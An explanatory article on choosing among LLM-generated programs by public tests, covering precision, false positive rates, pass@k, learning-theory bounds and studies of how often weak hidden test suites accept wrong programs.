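# Selecting LLM code samples by public tests: how well it predicts performance on hidden tests

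## Samples, public tests and hidden tests

A large language model (LLM) can write many different programs for the same task, and usually only some of them work. A common way to choose among them, called test-based selection, is to sample a batch of programs, run each one on the available tests (the *public tests*), and discard those that fail. A program that passes the public tests can still fail on other inputs, so researchers check the chosen program with *hidden tests*, which nobody used to choose it.

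### Many programs, few submissions

A *sample*, or candidate, is one program that a model, called the *generator*, writes for a given task. The generator works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so samples differ. One sample may open a loop where another calls a sorting function, and the rest of each program then builds on that choice. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Near zero, repeated runs give almost the same program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex models and found that the best temperature for one of them was 0.2 with a single sample per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. More variety helps with a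 hundred samples because only one has to be correct.

Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that at least one is correct. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem, and for 70.2% of the problems at least one of 100 samples was correct. The same holds in large codebases, where a sample is an edit to existing files. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 independent attempts at each of several real bug reports and feature requests. The share with at least one correct attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

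Both higher figures assume that someone can tell which sample is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the best sample as the one picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A programmer using autocomplete has no such oracle and wants to read one suggestion, not a hundred. Programming contests penalise wrong submissions or limit the total number of submissions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for example, allows 50 per problem.

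OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, reports how much such a cap lowers scores. Its o1-ioi system entered the 2024 olympiad, drew 10,000 samples for each part of each problem, and scored 213 points out of 600 with the 50 submissions it chose. Choosing 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold, so its samples already included many of the programs it needed. A better generator makes selection easier. OpenAI's later o3 model scored 395.64 on the same problems under the 50-submission limit, with a much simpler selection rule. But the number of points lost through poor selection can also grow with the number of samples. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, raised the number of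 samples from 50 to 5,000 on the 2025 problems. Their submitted score rose from 332 to 447, while their potential score without the cap rose faster.

The strongest systems still need several tries to solve hard problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals by solving all five problems, but two hours into the contest it had failed multiple times on two of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

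### Where the tests come from

In contests, the public tests are the few worked examples in the problem statement. The problems that Li, Choi and colleagues collected to train and test their contest system have about two each (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from more recent contests, averages about 2.64 per problem, according to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026). The organisers hold the hidden tests. Their server runs each submission on the full set and shows the competitor whether it passed, but not necessarily why it failed.

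Benchmark builders cannot always get a problem's hidden tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took both public and hidden tests from the contest site AtCoder. LeetCode does not release its hidden tests, so the researchers had a language model write programs that generate test inputs for LeetCode problems. The hidden tests used in a published result may therefore be substitutes made by researchers, and weak substitutes let wrong programs pass.

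HumanEval, an older benchmark, came with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and other researchers later added many more to make HumanEval+. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treated the original tests as public tests, available for choosing a sample, and the extended set as hidden tests. They did the same with MBPP, another older collection of short Python tasks.

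A software repository usually comes with tests. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real GitHub issues, gives the model an issue and the whole codebase. The tests used to judge a patch include those the project's developers wrote when they fixed the issue, at least one of which must fail before the fix and pass after it. A median of 51 further tests check that earlier behaviour still works. Someone choosing between patches has only the tests already in the repository. In September 2025, Anthropic sampled several patches per issue from its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded any that broke the visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the share of issues solved from 77.2% to 82.0%. The visible tests can only partly guide the choice, because they mostly check existing behaviour, and even a patch that changes nothing breaks none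 of them.

Some tasks come with no public tests. OpenAI notes that this is true of HackerRank Astra, a benchmark of project-style tasks, and Stroebl and colleagues expect human-written tests to be rare in real deployment. A model can then write tests from the task description, but these *generated tests* may contain the wrong expected output. In ordinary use there is no hidden set either, and users' own inputs take its place.

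### Reading the quantities off one table

*Filtering* means discarding every sample that fails a public test. The samples that remain are *survivors*. Suppose a generator writes 100 samples for one task, and 25 of them are correct, meaning that they pass the hidden tests.

| | Pass all public tests | Fail at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

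Filtering leaves 40 survivors. *Precision* is the share of survivors that are correct, 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The *false discovery rate* is the share that are wrong, 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. The *false positive rate* is the share of all wrong programs that pass the public tests, 15 out of 75, or 20%.

Li and colleagues and Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is the false discovery rate as defined here. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues also use "soundness" for the chance that the tests reject a wrong program. One minus soundness is the false positive rate as defined here. They put soundness at 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, so about a quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests, which is close to the rate in the invented table. Brown and colleagues use "precision" more loosely, for how often one can identify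 the correct samples.

The zero in the table is right only if every correct program passes all the public tests. This can fail when a generated test has a wrong expected output, or when a problem has several valid answers and the test accepts only one. It does not always hold for human-written tests either. Stroebl and colleagues set aside 14 HumanEval problems because programs that passed the extended tests had failed the original ones.

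The chance that at least one of k samples passes the hidden tests is *pass@k*, also known as *coverage*. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of samples N for each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this expression over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the N are all wrong. For the task in the table, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is 95.2%. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@10 from pass@1 instead, as 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94.4%, gives a biased estimate.

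No selection method can beat pass@k, because none can pick a correct program that the generator never wrote. Li and colleagues measure performance under a submission limit with *n@k*, the share of problems solved when the generator draws k samples and the method may submit at most n of them. The method may use the public tests but not the hidden ones. If n equals k, the method can submit every sample, so n@k is the same as pass@k. In the table, submitting one random survivor succeeds 62.5% of the time, submitting two different survivors 86.5%, and submitting three 95.4%. A result with ten submissions per problem is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for a user who runs only one program.

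One way to compare selection methods is by the *share of the possible gain*, which is a method's improvement over no selection divided by the improvement from perfect selection. In the table, a random sample is correct 25% of the time, and a random sample that survives filtering is correct 62.5% of the time. Perfect selection would be correct every time, so filtering achieves 37.5 of the 75 available percentage points, or half. For o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad, the same calculation gives 57 of 206 contest points, or 28%, using the score with 10,000 submissions as the ceiling.

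*Reranking* orders the samples by a score and takes the top one. The score may be the number of tests passed, a rating from another model acting as judge, or a measure from the generator itself. Chen and colleagues ranked the samples of a fine-tuned Codex by the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. This solved 44.5% of HumanEval, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% for perfect selection, so reranking achieved 17% of the possible gain. Reranking can follow filtering, but the judge then needs evidence beyond the public tests, because every remaining sample has passed them. The judge prompt printed in *JURIST* (2026) includes a warning that the hidden tests contain edge cases and boundary conditions missing from the examples.

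### A wrong program that passes

Take a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. A sample reads:

```python
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(x) for x in l if x > 0]
```

There are two public tests, and both use whole numbers only:

```python
assert get_positive([3, -1, 7]) == [3, 7]
assert get_positive([-2, 0, 5]) == [5]
```

The sample passes both. It picks out the right elements, but then converts each one to an integer, which leaves 3 and 7 as they were. A hidden test gives it a fraction:

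```python
assert get_positive([0.5, -2]) == [0.5]
```

The function returns `[0]`, although 0 is not positive. Stroebl and colleagues found this function body among CodeGen-6B's samples for a HumanEval problem whose original tests contain only integers. A single test with a fraction exposes the error, but more integer tests would not, because the conversion leaves integers unchanged.

*Test overfitting* occurs when a program passes the tests used to choose or repair it but fails others. Stroebl and colleagues read ten such programs, five from each of their two benchmarks, and sorted the faults into three kinds. The sample shows that each kind occurs, but it is too small to estimate how common each one is.

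Some programs contain wrong logic that the public tests never exercise. Examples are the integer conversion and a sample that sorted a string of number words ("three one three") but dropped the repeats.

Other samples mishandle an edge case, which is an unusual but legitimate input. One sample raised an error on an empty list where the extended tests expected an empty list back. It is harder to be sure that these samples are wrong, because Stroebl and colleagues point out that the problem statements often don't specify what should happen in such cases. Some of the failing samples may only handle the input differently from the way the test writer chose.

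The third kind is code that gives right answers too slowly. Public examples are short because people have to read them. Li and colleagues reprint a contest problem about typing with a backspace key in which the longest string in the public example has six letters, but the rules allow 100,000. A program whose running time grows with the square of the length would finish the example instantly but could easily exceed the two-second limit on a hidden test. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems. With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems, or 7.9% if programs that ran out of time on some tests but gave no wrong answers count as correct. The 7.9% is an upper estimate because some of those programs might have given wrong answers if they had finished.

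The public tests cannot distinguish between the 40 survivors, and in practice nobody can fill in the "correct" row of the table. The measurements therefore need to show how likely a program chosen for passing the public tests is to pass tests that had no part in the choice, and how that likelihood changes with the generator, the number of samples and the tests themselves.

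## Calculating what a pass on the public tests is worth

The programs that pass the same public tests can be mostly correct for one generator and mostly wrong for another. For a single task, we can calculate the precision of these survivors, meaning the share that are correct, from three numbers. If we also know the number of samples, we can calculate the chance that a randomly picked survivor is correct.

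### Precision from three numbers

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that a correct sample passes all the public tests, and f the false positive rate. Of all samples, a share tp is correct and passes, while a share f(1 − p) is wrong and passes. Precision is the correct part of that total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

For the earlier table of 100 samples, where p = 0.25, t = 1 and f = 0.2, this gives the same 62.5% as counting did.

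The ratio of correct survivors to wrong ones shows more clearly what the tests contribute:

$$\frac{\text{correct survivors}}{\text{wrong survivors}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The odds that a sample is correct are p to 1 − p before testing, and a pass multiplies them by t/f. In the table that multiplier is 5, so odds of 1 to 3 become 5 to 3. If the generator is right only 1% of the time on the task, and t and f stay the same, odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, a precision of 4.8%.

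In practice f changes with the generator, because it depends on the generator's mistakes as well as on the tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval's original tests, so anyone who changes the generator has to measure f again.

Adding tests lowers f or leaves it unchanged, but it can also lower t. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that a new test may fail correct programs because its input breaks a constraint of the problem. Adding tests still improves precision whenever t/f rises. For example, if extra tests cut f from 10% to 5% and t from 100% to 90%, the multiplier t/f rises from 10 to 18.

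### The chance that a random survivor is correct

Write a = tp for the chance that a sample is both correct and passes, and s = a + f(1 − p) for the chance that it passes at all. If a system draws N samples and submits a random survivor, its chance of success is

$$S = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

where having no survivor counts as a failure.

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes the public tests. Each sample fails them with probability 1 − s, so all N fail with probability (1 − s)^N. The factor a/s is precision. The two factors multiply because the samples are independent, so the number of other samples that passed doesn't affect the chance that a given passing sample is correct.

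Iyengar proves the formula by another route, which also covers systems that stop early. Give every sample a random arrival time u between 0 and 1, and submit the first arrival that passes. This is the same as picking a survivor at random. A given sample wins with a correct program if it is correct and passes, which has probability a, and if none of the other N − 1 samples both arrived earlier and passed. Each of those stays out of the way with probability 1 − su. Adding up over all samples and all arrival times gives

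$$\int_0^1 N a\,(1-su)^{N-1}\,du = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

A system that draws samples one at a time and stops at the first pass therefore succeeds as often as one that draws all N and picks at random from those that pass.

For a single task, S rises with N towards a ceiling of a/s, because more samples only raise the chance of having something to submit. Each extra sample multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − s, so about 3/s samples are enough to reach 95% of the ceiling.

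On a hard task, one sample in a thousand might be correct (p = 0.001), with every correct program passing the public tests (t = 1) and one wrong program in a hundred also passing (f = 0.01). With 1,000 samples, coverage is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But s is 0.01099, so the ceiling a/s on S is about 9.1%, and S has practically reached it. On average, about eleven samples pass and one of them is correct.

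| Samples N | Coverage | Success S |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

At ten samples the two columns are nearly equal, because there is only about a 10% chance that at least one wrong program will pass the public tests. Iyengar proves that, when t = 1, success falls short of coverage by at most N × f. A selection step can therefore look almost perfect when tested on a handful of samples and still gain very little from the next thousand.

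With a single sample the formula reduces to S = tp, so filtering cannot help, and it does harm if t is below 1. Iyengar gives an example from software repair in which a language model, rather than a test suite, decided which patches to accept. With one patch per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and there were no others to use instead.

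### Whether to improve the tests or the generator

The next table gives S for 1,000 samples with t = 1.

| | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| p = 0.01 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| p = 0.1 | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| p = 0.5 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

When p is small, success depends mainly on the ratio of f to p. It is about 9% when f is ten times p, about 50% when they are equal, and about 91% when f is a tenth of p. Better tests help most on tasks that the generator rarely solves. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises success by 41 percentage points at p = 0.01 but only 8 at p = 0.5.

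The number of samples matters only in the top right corner. The ceiling there is 50%, but 14% of the time no program passes the public tests, which lowers S to 43.3%. Cutting f by another factor of ten would raise S to 61%, close to the coverage of 63%. After that, only more samples or a better generator would help.

These values of f are realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* measured a mean false positive rate of 8.27% on a random sample of 300 problems, and adding generated tests lowered it to 2.11%. With t = 1, the precision formula shows that this reduction raises precision from 11% to 32% at p = 0.01, from 57% to 84% at p = 0.1, and from 92% to 98% at p = 0.5. The rates varied a good deal between problems, though. Before the tests were added, 81 of the 300 problems had a rate above 5%, and 27 still did afterwards.

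The success formula assumes that the samples for a task are independent. Samples drawn separately from one fixed prompt are independent even if many are identical, just as dice rolls are independent even if a number repeats. They are not independent if the generator is given its earlier attempts. The formula also doesn't apply if the system removes duplicates before picking, because a mistake shared by 500 samples then counts once, the same as a mistake made in one. Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't account for duplicated and near-duplicated answers, and warns that they may bias its results most when N is large.

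### Why wrong selections build up across a set of tasks

The values of p, t and f apply to a single task, so putting averages into the formula gives the wrong answer for a set of tasks. Iyengar illustrates this with 128 mathematics problems, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

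When Stroebl and colleagues let models resample on HumanEval until a program passed, the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts allowed. The mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains this result, even though the chances on any given task are the same at each attempt. Easy tasks finish within a few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a pass is weaker evidence that the program is correct.

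Their appendix contains a small model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of samples on them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and 13% of samples on them are correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is then 96.4% on easy tasks and 37.4% on hard ones. Hard tasks make up 42% of the set at the start, 83% of those still open after one attempt, and 97% after two. If the system submits the first program that passes, the outcomes are:

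| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing passed | Wrong share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 28.2% |

Correct submissions increase in every row, as they must if S never falls on any single task, but wrong submissions increase faster. Of the programs that first pass on the second attempt, 42% are wrong.

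Whether extra attempts are worth making depends on how heavily a wrong program counts against a correct one. On a single task, every attempt has the same chances, so if the first is worth making, so is the hundredth. In the mixed set, extra attempts help only up to a point. If a correct program gains one point and a wrong one loses one, the net score per 100 tasks is 44.9 with one attempt, 47.2 with two and 43.4 with ten.

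In this model, pooled precision can also overstate a selection method's success rate. The average p over the whole set is 0.559, and with f = 0.25 the formula gives a precision of 83.5%, but selection with unlimited attempts would succeed on only 71.6% of tasks. The pooled figure is higher because it counts every survivor, and easy tasks produce more survivors, even though each task gets only one submission. An evaluation should calculate the success rate for each task and then average the rates.

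Real tasks vary in both p and f rather than falling into two groups. On the CodeContests problems that Iyengar examined, no wrong programs passed the public tests on most tasks, but a great many passed on a few. The speed of the rise also differs between generators. Stroebl and colleagues found that it was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and could find no intuitive reason for the difference.

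### Selection as fitting to a small sample

These calculations need a value for f, which nobody knows for a new task. A result from learning theory uses only the number of candidates and the number of tests. It treats each candidate program as a hypothesis and the public tests as data. With many hypotheses and few data points, some hypothesis may fit the data by luck.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the result in *Occam's razor* (1987), and Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, repeats the short proof. Call the chance that a program gives a wrong answer on a random input its error rate. A program whose error rate is above e passes one random test with probability less than 1 − e, and m independent tests with probability less than (1 − e)^m. Among k candidates, the chance that at least one such program passes everything is therefore at most k(1 − e)^m. That last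 step is a union bound: the chance that any of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Since (1 − e)^m is at most exp(−em), the total stays below a chosen risk d if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln k + \ln(1/d)}{e}$$

With that many tests, there is a probability of at least 1 − d that every survivor has an error rate of at most e.

For 1,000 candidates, an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, the number of tests needed is (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 100. The number of candidates has little effect. It takes 30 tests for one candidate, 53 for ten and about 170 for a million. The error rate matters far more, and lowering it to 1% with 1,000 candidates takes about 990 tests.

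Long programs need no more tests than short ones. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof works because the search covered few rules, not because the rules were simple. A 300-line program picked from ten candidates has the same guarantee as a one-line program picked from ten.

There are far too few public tests for this guarantee to be useful. With 1,000 candidates and three tests, k(1 − e)^m falls to 5% only at an error rate of 96%. With eight tests, roughly HumanEval's average, that error rate is still 71%.

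Survivors can be good even when the guarantee is empty, because the bound covers the worst case and does not depend on p. If a generator is right 90% of the time and f is 0.2, a survivor has a 98% chance of being correct, no matter how few tests it took to reach that f.

As tests are added, f tends to fall slowly, because the wrong programs that pass the first few tests are mostly ones that rarely fail. A program with error rate q passes m random tests with probability (1 − q)^m, and f is the average of this over all the wrong samples. Suppose half of the wrong samples fail on 90% of inputs and the other half on 5%. Three tests remove nearly all of the first half and leave f at 43%. Thirty tests still leave it at 11%.

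### How far the bound applies to public tests

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does meet the theory's conditions. The model sees 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, and writes up to five programs. The system then picks the program that does best on another 100 examples, which the model has not seen. With GPT-5-Thinking and tools, the chosen program was right on all of 10,000 fresh examples for ten of the thirteen tasks. Selection on random, unseen examples can thus do far better than the theory guarantees. The paper's bound allows for the case in which no candidate is perfect. For five candidates, 100 examples and a 5% risk that the bound fails, it permits an error rate about 35 percentage points above that of a good candidate.

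Besides differing in number from those 100 tests, a contest's public examples appear in the problem statement, so the generator reads them before writing any code. The proof needs a set of candidates that does not depend on the tests, but a generator that has seen the tests can fit its programs to them. One way to repair the proof is to count every program the generator could have written as a candidate. Singhal and colleagues give the size of that set as the number of possible symbols raised to the power of the program's length. For programs of 100 characters from an alphabet of 128, ln k is 485, and a 10% error rate requires about 4,900 tests instead of about 100.

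Public examples are also not random inputs, since people write them to be read. Rivest requires the examples to come from the same distribution that is later used to measure the error, and contest organisers break that rule on purpose. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), they design their tests to catch wrong solutions. A program that does well on inputs resembling the examples may be tested on quite different ones in the hidden set.

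A carefully chosen test can also be worth more than a random one. If one input in twenty contains a positive fraction, random testing needs twenty tests on average to expose the integer-conversion fault described earlier, while someone who thinks to try a positive fraction needs only one. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* accounts for this by replacing the error rate with a *counterexample rate*, the chance that a test from the available source has the right expected output and exposes a given wrong program. Its guarantee depends on the lowest such rate among the wrong candidates. If the source produces only whole-number tests, the rate for the integer-conversion program is zero, so there is no guarantee.

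Duplicates, by contrast, make the bound too pessimistic. Two programs that give the same output on every input pass or fail together, so k should count distinct behaviours, not samples. If 1,000 samples behave in only 30 different ways, the requirement drops from about 100 tests to 64. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) provides indirect evidence that wrong programs overlap a great deal. It reduced the wrong programs collected for each problem to a much smaller set, whose size is the rank of a binary matrix. Rank can be lower than the number of distinct behaviours, so this does not settle what k should be. The saving is modest in any case, because the number of tests required depends only on the logarithm of k. Overlap has a larger effect on f, since one common mistake that happens to pass the examples can account for most of the wrong programs that survive on a task.

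The bound concerns error rates, but a contest or benchmark usually requires a program to pass every hidden test. If there are 50 hidden tests, drawn at random from the same source as the public ones, a program with an error rate of 10% has a 0.5% chance of passing them all, and one with an error rate of 1% has a 61% chance. A program needs an error rate of about 0.1% to have a 95% chance, and for 1,000 candidates the bound then requires roughly 9,700 public tests. This calculation assumes that the hidden tests are random. A program that fails only on an empty list may have an error rate close to zero on ordinary inputs, but it counts as correct only if the hidden set doesn't contain an empty list.

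## Checking whether the hidden tests can reveal wrong programs

Measurements of how well selection works count a program as correct if it passes the hidden tests. If those tests are weak, some wrong programs pass and selection looks better than it is. In the earlier table, 40 of 100 samples pass the public tests and 25 of those 40 are correct, so the true precision is 62.5%. If the hidden tests miss five of the 15 wrong samples in that group, the measured precision is 75%, and if they only repeat the public tests, it is 100%. Hidden tests can also reject correct programs, which makes selection look worse than it is. If they catch all 15 wrong samples but also reject five correct ones, the measured precision is 50%.

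The hidden tests missed only five of the 75 wrong programs. But the public tests had already removed 60, so the hidden tests missed a third of the 15 that remained. A hidden suite may reject nearly all wrong programs in general and still miss many of those that pass the public tests.

### How often accepted programs are wrong

In 2022, Li and colleagues checked several datasets by hand. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved according to the dataset's own tests, and read one passing program per problem.

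| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These are false discovery rates, and they are rough estimates. The 4% is two programs out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the number of samples per problem affects the result, and it was 200 on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. The strength of the generator affects the result too.

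The 46% in the last row includes the 4%, so 42% of the programs used a correct method that was too slow. A later paper, *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), also gives the 60% and 46% figures in its introduction, and describes the whole 46% as correct but inefficient. These appear to be the same measurements, so they add no evidence.

The raw CodeContests tests were weak partly because the contest site Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. Li and colleagues made more tests from the existing inputs by flipping bits in binary ones, raising or lowering integers at random, and swapping or changing characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer. They stopped once a problem had 200 new tests or had used ten hours of processor time. None of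 these changes turns a short input into a long one, which is consistent with so many slow programs still passing.

The fall from 62% to 4% is also partly due to the choice of problems. Li and colleagues dropped any validation or test problem that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. If that output was "YES", a program that always prints "YES" could pass.

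### Building stronger tests

EvalPlus, published by Jiawei Liu and colleagues in 2023, extended HumanEval and MBPP into HumanEval+ and MBPP+ by adding test inputs. A language model generates some starting inputs from a reference solution. A program then produces many more by *type-aware mutation*, which recombines and alters existing inputs while keeping their types, so a list of integers produces other lists of integers. Running the reference solution on these inputs gives the expected outputs.

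That last step makes each test only as reliable as the reference solution. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dropped two problems because their reference solutions failed the extended tests. A reference can also share a fault with the program under test, so that the two agree and the program passes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found one such case in MBPP+.

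Testing solutions to contest problems requires larger and more unusual inputs than mutation tends to produce. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. It finishes quickly on random trees because they are shallow, but runs out of time on a tree that is one long chain.

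The HardTests dataset has 26,600 problems. For each problem, a language model writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes programs that generate random inputs within the stated limits. If the answer is a category, such as yes or no, the programs generate inputs for each category instead. The model then describes some flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would break them. Another model-written program discards inputs that violate the problem's rules. Up to eight human solutions compute the outputs, and a problem's tests count as reliable only if two of those solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

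He et al. tested the result on 1,253 problems, with ten programs per problem from each of three language models, and took the true verdicts from official tests or the contest site's judge. They also used human submissions to 800 problems. In the next table, recall is the share of correct programs that pass, written as t in the previous section. TACO is an older dataset for which a language model wrote the test inputs directly.

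| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall | Human submissions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% / 79.0% | 87.8% / 75.4% | 81.5% / 80.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% / 86.0% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 77.9% / 86.3% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 42.4% / 92.3% | 80.9% / 97.7% | 62.7% / 94.2% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2% / 91.7% | 93.2% / 96.5% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

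For the Qwen model, the generator programs nearly doubled precision compared with directly written inputs and lowered recall by less than one point. Even so, about a fifth of the accepted Qwen programs were wrong, and 44% were wrong on the hardest problems. The same tests were much more precise on GPT-4o's programs, as expected, because GPT-4o is right more often. On human submissions, they were slightly less precise than TACO's tests. One likely reason is that HardTests' advantage is on large inputs, and only 15% of the humans' wrong programs failed by running out of time, compared with 30% of the models'.

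*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the CodeContests tests. One language-model agent writes a program that generates inputs, along with about 20 commands that make it produce different sizes and special cases. A second agent writes a validator, which checks each input against the rules in the problem statement, and the first agent corrects any errors it finds. To compare the old and new tests, the researchers ran them on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. These covered 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each.

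They report t, the share of correct programs that pass, and 1 − f, the share of wrong programs that fail, but not precision. Almost twice as many problems reached 90% on both measures with the largest version of the new tests as with the old ones. Even the smallest version, with about 25 tests per problem against 101 in the original, brought over 80% more problems to that level than the old tests did, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their strength. Tests that score 90% on both measures still have a precision of only 8% if the generator is right 1% of the time.

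### Wrong programs that good suites still accept

The tests that contest organisers write also let some wrong programs through. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems. They gave a coding agent each problem statement and one human solution, and asked it to write tests that would expose wrong programs. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the submissions. Its tests showed that 589 of the accepted submissions (2.9%) were wrong. Five different agents together found 906 (4.4%). Both counts are minimums, since the tests may have missed other faults, and they cover a sample of early submissions, not the whole site.

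Much of the work went into checking that failures came from wrong programs rather than faulty tests. Eight accepted solutions had to supply the expected output, and a validator had to confirm that the input was legal. The first agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 of these because a larger panel of accepted programs contradicted the eight references, and 123 of those came from a single problem. They withdrew another 15 that were only rounding differences. Without these checks, nearly a fifth of the failures would have been wrongly counted as program errors.

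The official tests were still slightly better overall. When Xie and colleagues reran them on submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of logic errors, while the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%.

A second experiment is closer to selection by public tests because it used only programs that had passed the public examples. Language models wrote these 596 programs for 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026, and at least one of the compared test suites exposed a logic error in 63 of them. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95.2% of the 63, and tests made by the CodeContests+ method caught 80.9%. These percentages are useful for ranking the suites, but they don't measure the share of all wrong programs among the 596 that each suite catches, because the other 533 may include errors that every suite missed.

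The same caution applies to suites with perfect scores. For *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected over 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems from olympiads and university contests. Automatically generated tests rejected 89.9% of the wrong solutions. Sixty-seven experienced competitors then wrote more tests until the suites rejected every wrong solution in the collection and accepted every correct one. Because the competitors wrote those tests to break these particular solutions, the perfect score doesn't show how many new mistakes the suites would catch, especially mistakes made by a language model.

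### Correct programs that the tests reject

The validity of hidden tests matters as much as their strength. When Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, only 67.1% of the inputs obeyed the rules of their problems. The rest had been kept because 30 correct solutions gave the same output. If a problem specifies a positive number and the test supplies zero, 30 programs may happen to handle zero the same way while another correct program crashes. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the known-correct submissions.

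This is compatible with the 4% that Li and colleagues found. They read only programs that had passed, so they could not have found correct programs that the tests rejected. They also looked only at validation problems, whereas nearly all the problems in the larger study must have come from the training set.

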